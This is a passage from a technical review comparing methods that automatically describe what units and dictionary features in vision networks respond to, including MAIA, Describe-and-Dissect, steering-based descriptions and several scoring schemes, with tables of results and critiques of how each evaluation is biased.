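On the images that should activate the units, MAIA's descriptions led to higher average activations than MILAN's in all three networks, often close to those from the experts' descriptions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the evidence was gathered, because GPT-4V was also a far more capable model than MILAN's captioner. Removing tools from the same agent is a better test of the experiments. MAIA did worse on average with only the top images or only generated ones, though both versions still worked fairly well. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better generator, improved the results, which suggests that poor generated images were limiting the agent.

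The MAIA paper also tested the system on 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions were known. The units were built from an object detector. One might respond to stripes, another to either trains or instruments, and another to a dog only if there was also a leash. Human judges saw the correct description and picked which of two other descriptions was closer to it.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
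|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |

The 53% is best read as a tie, since the experts described only about 21 of these units. The paper reports a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but a margin that small would require almost a million judgements. The experts' larger lead over MILAN suggests they may have been somewhat better than MAIA, although the comparisons cover different sets of units.

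MAIA still made mistakes that a supervisor would have to catch. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it showed confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. The editing model also sometimes failed to follow instructions, so a neuron's activation could stay the same because the image had not changed.

The experiments are expensive too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, at about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. These costs include second attempts for units that got no description the first time, about 10 in the ResNet-50 and 20 in the transformer. At the same rates, describing the 131,072 dictionary features in Zhang and colleagues' single layer would cost between $85,000 and $152,000. The smaller open models it tested could not replace GPT-4o, partly because they failed to write working code.

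Newer open models have made this more practical. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened MAIA prompt for vision-language models that run locally, and uses it to label dictionary features. The prompt recommends small experiments of one to three pictures or edits each, and the agent must conclude after 25 rounds. This limits the computation per feature, but a feature with several meanings may need more tests.

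### Steering a blank image

All these methods change the images and measure the unit's response. Ferrando and colleagues instead change the unit and have a language model describe the effect. This requires an image encoder that feeds a language model, as in Gemma 3 or InternVL3, so it would not work on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

They give the encoder a plain white image. If h_j is the vector at patch j in the chosen layer and d is the direction of the dictionary feature, they replace h_j at every patch with

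h_j + α d.

The number α, chosen using 500 features, sets the strength of the intervention. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the language model describes the "highlighted element" in the image. Since there are no photographs, there are no neighboring objects, such as a bird beside a branch, to mislead the language model. Replacing the white image with a black one or random noise gave similar results.

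In a second version, called steering-informed top-k, they add the same direction while the encoder processes the feature's top five images. The explainer then has both the photographs and a stronger signal about which part of them matters. The table compares the methods, and those that include top images use masks.

| Encoder and layer | Source of the description | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP |
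|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | Steering alone | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| | Top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| | Both | **0.216** | **0.788** | **0.461** | **0.193** |
| InternVL3, middle | Steering alone | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| | Top images | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | **0.199** |
| | Both | **0.228** | **0.823** | **0.254** | **0.199** |
| Gemma 3, later | Steering alone | **0.204** | 0.773 | 1.473 | 0.182 |
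| | Top images | 0.194 | 0.782 | 1.453 | 0.188 |
| | Both | 0.196 | **0.810** | **1.691** | **0.190** |

Steering alone is usually the weakest, and combining both sources is best on most measures. The exception is IoU in Gemma 3's later layer, where steering alone scores highest, although Ferrando and colleagues write that the combination is best on every measure. Combining the sources helps most clearly on generated pictures. In Gemma 3's middle layer, it raises the synthetic activation score by 40% but the IoU by only 0.005. When the combination uses heatmaps instead of masks, its AUROC rises further, to 0.838 in the middle layer and 0.908 in the later one.

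Steering may score lower partly because it shows how the rest of the model uses a feature, while these measures test which images activate it. The two will often match, but they don't have to. Adding the direction at every patch is also unnatural for a feature such as an eye, which normally occupies a few patches. It suits textures and backgrounds better, and Ferrando and colleagues found that steering was good at bringing out low-level features. One description it produced was of a blurred background that creates a sense of depth.

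### Controls and a spurious bird

A fluent description of a blank image could come from the prompt or the disturbance rather than the feature. Besides the random-direction control mentioned earlier, Ferrando and colleagues tested for this on the same 1,000 features using other features' directions.

| Direction added to the blank image | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
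| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

The real directions clearly carry information about the features. Synthetic activation is the most convincing measure because it falls almost to zero in both controls. The CLIP score is the least convincing, since it differs by only 0.007 between real and random directions. The combined method has no matching control. Adding random directions while the encoder processes the top images would show how much of the method's gain depends on using the real direction.

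Gemma 3 27B described a bird in flight when given a blank white image with no feature steered. If a feature has too little effect on the model, its description could simply be the model's default output. A simple precaution would be to collect many unsteered answers and distrust any steering description that resembles them. Using a larger language model doesn't remove the problem. Descriptions from steering improved as Ferrando and colleagues moved from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, but only the largest model described a bird without steering.

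Combining the methods doesn't remove contextual bias either. Adding steering to masks reduced the number of backgrounds described as animals from 23 to 12 for Gemma 3 and from 19 to 13 for InternVL3.

### Agreement between methods

Steering can also help to choose a description even when the final one comes from another method. Ferrando and colleagues found that the closer a feature's top-image description was in meaning to its steering description, the better the top-image description scored on every measure except Gemma 3's CLIP score. Agreement is useful evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. A top-image description can be influenced by a bird that happens to be in the photographs, while a steering description uses a blank image but depends on a good choice of α. The methods are not fully independent, though, since the same language model writes both descriptions and may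 prefer the same familiar words.

For their final set of descriptions, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature's three descriptions on the four measures and chose the one with the best total rank. The combined method won most often, while steering and top images won about equally often, so even the method that was weakest on average sometimes gave the best description. They then discarded every feature whose winning description had an IoU below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 active features kept a description.

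## How the methods compare when their descriptions are scored

Studies that compare several methods disagree about which is best, mostly because their tests measure different things. Describe-and-Dissect scores much higher than the other methods when people rate descriptions against a unit's top images. When the score covers all of a unit's activations, Describe-and-Dissect does no better than CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label from a fixed list.

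### Ratings of the top images

Bai and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate descriptions of 800 units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each unit, three workers saw the ten images that activated it most and one description from each of four methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each description fitted most of the images and chose the best one.

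| Method | ResNet-50 rating | Chosen as best | ResNet-18 rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

The lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the test favors Describe-and-Dissect. The workers saw images ranked by that method's rule, which may have put MILAN at a disadvantage. The question about "most" of the images also closely matches Describe-and-Dissect's prompt for GPT-3.5.

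Bai and colleagues discarded a response if the description the worker chose as best was not among those the worker had rated highest. This removed 27% of the responses for ResNet-50 and 26% for ResNet-18. The check misses some careless responses, because a worker answering at random would pass it 36% of the time. If random answers caused all the discards, about a fifth of the remaining responses would be random too. Random responses would make the differences between methods look smaller than they are, so they can't explain the lead.

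A more serious limitation is that the workers saw no images outside the top ten. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets. Recall is the share of activating images that a description fits, and precision is the share of images it fits that activate the unit. IoU here counts whole images instead of positions.

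| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ratings of how well a description fits a unit's top images measure only recall, so "animal" does as well as "pet" for a unit that responds to pets. These ratings show that Describe-and-Dissect describes the images it receives well, but a description can fit those images and also fit thousands of others that don't activate the unit.

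### Similarity to a known answer

For each unit in the final layer of a classifier, the correct description is the name of its class. Bai and colleagues used this to compare Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN on all 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50. Average similarity to the class names, measured with the text model MPNet, was 0.459 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.279 for MILAN. The gap was smaller with CLIP (0.760 against 0.708) and very small with BERTScore (0.829 against 0.821), probably because almost any pair of short texts scores fairly high on these two measures.

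The test leaves out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because a fixed list of concepts can contain the class names. That is fair, but it means the test can't show whether free-text descriptions name classes better than a good list does.

A method that simply named the main object in each photograph would do well on this test, because training makes each output unit respond to one class that already has a name. The same method would do badly on many other units, since a unit in the middle of the network may respond to a texture or to grass around animals.

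### The "depictions" baseline

The human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS can serve as reference answers for units in the middle layers. Bai and colleagues used 103 units from a ResNet-152, each with at least two reasonably similar annotations. As a control, they described every unit with the single word "depictions".

| Description | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
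| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Annotators compared with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

On average, the control description "depictions" scores higher than all three methods on every measure, although it contains no information about any unit. Describe-and-Dissect does slightly better than the control in layer 4 on CLIP similarity and BERTScore, but not on MPNet.

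This is because the annotators agree little with one another. On two of the three measures, "depictions" is closer to the annotations than the annotations are to one another, so the test favors vague descriptions.

The scores also can't rank the three methods reliably. Describe-and-Dissect comes first with CLIP and last with MPNet, on the same descriptions of the same units. The BERTScores that Hernandez and colleagues report for MILAN rely on annotations from the same dataset, so giving every unit the same description would be a useful control there too.

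Oikarinen and colleagues object to the whole approach because it assumes that every unit has one correct description. A polysemantic unit may need several, and some visual patterns have no common name.

### Generated images

Kopf and colleagues use CoSy to score descriptions without reference texts. They generate 50 images from each description and compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary validation images. They compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT this way. INVERT labels a unit with the dataset label that has the highest AUROC on labelled photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for 50 random units in a late layer of each network.

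| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Kopf and colleagues conclude that INVERT does best overall on AUROC. It scores highest on four networks, but its weak result on DINO brings its average down to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect. INVERT also has an advantage, which they acknowledge, because it chooses its labels by AUROC in the first place. On their other measure, the mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect leads on five of the six networks. This measure is

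MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) / s,

where s is the standard deviation on the control images.

MILAN averages 0.56, only a little above the 0.5 expected from an irrelevant description. Its descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. "Nothing" deserves a low score, but "white areas" could be correct for some units, so part of MILAN's poor result may be due to the generator.

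Scores generally fell in the earlier layers of ResNet18, where FALCON, like MILAN, scored around 0.5. Kopf and colleagues had turned off the filters that restrict FALCON to units with enough strongly activating images, because fewer than 50 units would have passed. This let them sample units at random, but it also meant they scored FALCON on units it was designed to skip.

Describe-and-Dissect was not in this comparison. It would probably have an advantage similar to INVERT's, because its last step already chooses the description whose generated images activate the unit well.

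### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Scoring with generated images penalizes descriptions that are too broad more than ones that are too narrow, which is the opposite of the bias in ratings. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures generated from "terrier" will activate it strongly, so "terrier" can score as well as "dog". Pictures generated from "animal" will include cats and horses, which lowers the score.

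Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for such biases, using the two tests on which weighted PMI had mixed results. One test is for descriptions that are too narrow and the other is for descriptions that are too broad, and a reliable score should fall noticeably in both. In a separate experiment, they measured how well each score separates right from wrong concepts for units with a known function, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0.

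| Score | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, as in ratings of top images | 98.7% of units | 0% | 0.67 |
| AUROC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, half top and half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

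AUROC barely drops when a description is too narrow, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active only on dogs, which appear in 1% of images, and a narrow description leaves half of the dogs unlabelled. The labelled dogs still activate the unit more than about 99.5% of the control images do, and as much as the rest, so the AUROC only falls from 1 to 0.9975.

The two rows for correlation differ only in the choice of images. Many studies of language models score descriptions on a mixture of top and random examples to save money, but including so many top examples makes the score more like recall.

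### Scores across the whole range of activations

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labels based on extreme activations are good enough for many purposes but miss information at moderate levels. To include those levels, *Beyond Top Activations*, published in its final form in 2026, scores descriptions by correlation:

ρ = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c).

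Here a_i is the unit's activation on image i, and c_i is the estimated probability that the described concept is in image i. The bars are averages and the σs are standard deviations, both over all n images.

Having three people label all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per description. The study reduces this to $2.16 by showing raters only 180 images. It uses SigLIP to predict which images contain the concept, then mostly picks images that should contribute a lot to the correlation. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image that is ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw gets a tenth of the weight.

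In a trial with known labels, the raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a concept present in 50 of the 50,000 images, that error rate would produce roughly 300 false positives for every true positive. So the study combines three raters' votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, the resulting probability is 15% if two of the three raters vote yes and 66% if all three do. If SigLIP sets the prior at 90%, two yes votes give 97%.

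The study compares five methods on 100 random units from layer 4 of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. It restricts Linear Explanations, which normally gives a weighted sum of concepts, to a single concept.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
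| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but the columns with the SigLIP prior probably exaggerate its lead. This version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so when SigLIP wrongly detects a concept, the same mistake can affect both the description and the score. With the fixed prior, its lead over Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA is statistically significant on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant on either (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

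So the captioning methods score lower than the one simpler method that fits a unit's whole range of activations. How they compare with the other simple methods is less clear. With the fixed prior, Describe-and-Dissect is level with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on ResNet-50 and lies between them on the transformer, with standard errors of about 0.01. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a smaller, earlier version of the study with 90 images and two raters per description, placed Describe-and-Dissect second on ResNet-50 under the fixed prior. The order below first place is therefore not settled, but Describe-and-Dissect no longer leads, as it did by a wide margin in the ratings.

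*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the weak results of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA to descriptions that are too specific and uneven in quality. MAIA produced some of the best descriptions, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but it also produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which describes nothing.

The human study excluded MILAN and Network Dissection because they scored poorly in a preliminary round that used SigLIP instead of human raters. On ResNet-50, MILAN scored 0.092 and Network Dissection 0.124, compared with 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.241 for Linear Explanations. A version of Linear Explanations that learns from ImageNet's labels instead of SigLIP scored 0.179, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.190. This lower score is another sign that a method does better when SigLIP both produces and scores its descriptions, although the label version also has fewer concepts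 to choose from.

MILAN's low score of 0.019 on the transformer means little because the study used each unit's activation at a single summary token. This left no activation map, so MILAN received a mask with the same value everywhere.

### Why even the best scores are low

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a description's score also depends on how interpretable the unit is. One ResNet-50 unit in the human study responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can predict its activations well. The description of a transformer unit that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats had a correlation above 0.5.

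Letting a description include more concepts raises its score more than switching between most of the methods does. In the automatic test on ResNet-50, the score for Linear Explanations rose from 0.241 to 0.377 when it could use several concepts per description (4.7 on average). This suggests that many of these units are better described by a list of concepts, which a captioning method could also write if its prompt asked for one.

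The study did not include dictionary features. It predicts that methods based on language models will do better on these, since a feature with one meaning is easier to describe from its top images. That seems likely, but it still needs to be tested.

### Using a description to find a unit

In a more practical test, Bai and colleagues also took the name of a class that the network was not trained to recognise, found the layer 4 unit with the most similar description, and measured how well its activation picked out images of that class. For the CIFAR-100 classes, the average AUROC was 0.740 with descriptions from Describe-and-Dissect and 0.651 with descriptions from MILAN.

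The researchers behind *Beyond Top Activations* reran this test with more methods and an open language model, Llama 3.1, in Describe-and-Dissect.

| Classes from | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations scores highest again, this time against true class labels and without SigLIP in the scoring. This makes it less likely that it did well in the human study only because it shared a model with the test. However, the margins are small, and CIFAR-10 has just ten classes. The test also favours short labels that resemble class names, so we learn little from it about descriptions like "grass around animals".

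### Scoring a description on the images behind it

A test is circular if it scores a description on the images that produced it, because a description of something those images share by accident will still score well. Suppose a unit responds to branches and is active on 1,000 of 50,000 images. Birds appear in 900 of those 1,000 images, and in 3,000 of the full 50,000. The wrong description "birds" will fit about nine of the top ten images, so raters will score it highly.

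Testing on other top images only partly solves this. If all five exemplars happen to contain a fence, new top images will probably show that the fence was a coincidence. But the new images come from the same collection, so about 90% of them will still contain birds.

Sampling the full range adds the 2,100 images of birds without branches. The precision of "birds" is then 900 / 3,000 = 30%. If the unit is treated as either on or off, its correlation with "birds" is about 0.5, compared with 1 for "branches". The images could not reveal the mistake if every bird in the collection were perched on a branch.

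Even if every bird in the dataset appears with branches, an image generator can draw one in flight without them. But the generator may also add branches unprompted, so generated images reduce circularity most when researchers deliberately vary the surroundings.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate images for writing and scoring descriptions, but *Beyond Top Activations* itself mostly uses the same 50,000 validation images for both. This is probably a minor problem for methods that choose one label using thousands of images, but it would matter more for an explainer that is given only five.

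### Why the rankings conflict

Bai and colleagues place Describe-and-Dissect well ahead of CLIP-Dissect, but *Beyond Top Activations* does not. The main difference between the two evaluations is that Bai and colleagues' raters saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most. The choice of layers is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Describe-and-Dissect led the ratings in layer 4 as well as in earlier layers. The change of language model may contribute, but Llama 2 did no worse than GPT-3.5 in Bai and colleagues' small test.

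MILAN scores close to Describe-and-Dissect on the human annotations and far behind it on output units. MILAN learned to imitate annotations of this kind, so it writes general phrases that score well against them, but a description of an output unit has to name a particular class.

In CoSy, INVERT scores slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect on AUROC, but CLIP-Dissect scores higher on the mean activation difference. Because INVERT optimises AUROC, its small leads on that score are weak evidence that its labels are better.

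### Which scores to report together

The main score should be correlation over the full range of activations, measured on images that the explainer did not use. It penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, and it was the best of the 18 scores at separating right concepts from wrong ones. If a model such as SigLIP helps with the labelling, the result without that model's prior should appear beside the main result, especially when the same model helped to write the descriptions.

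Recall and precision should accompany it because a correlation of 0.2 doesn't show what went wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall with human ratings of top images and precision with generated images, then combining them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the pet unit, this gives 0.80 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". Low recall suggests the description omits one of the unit's meanings, and low precision suggests it is too general or names only the context.

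Every comparison should also include two baselines, one that uses the same description for every unit and one that shuffles the real descriptions between units. Both are easy to add, and the first was enough to show that similarity to MILANNOTATIONS could not rank the methods.
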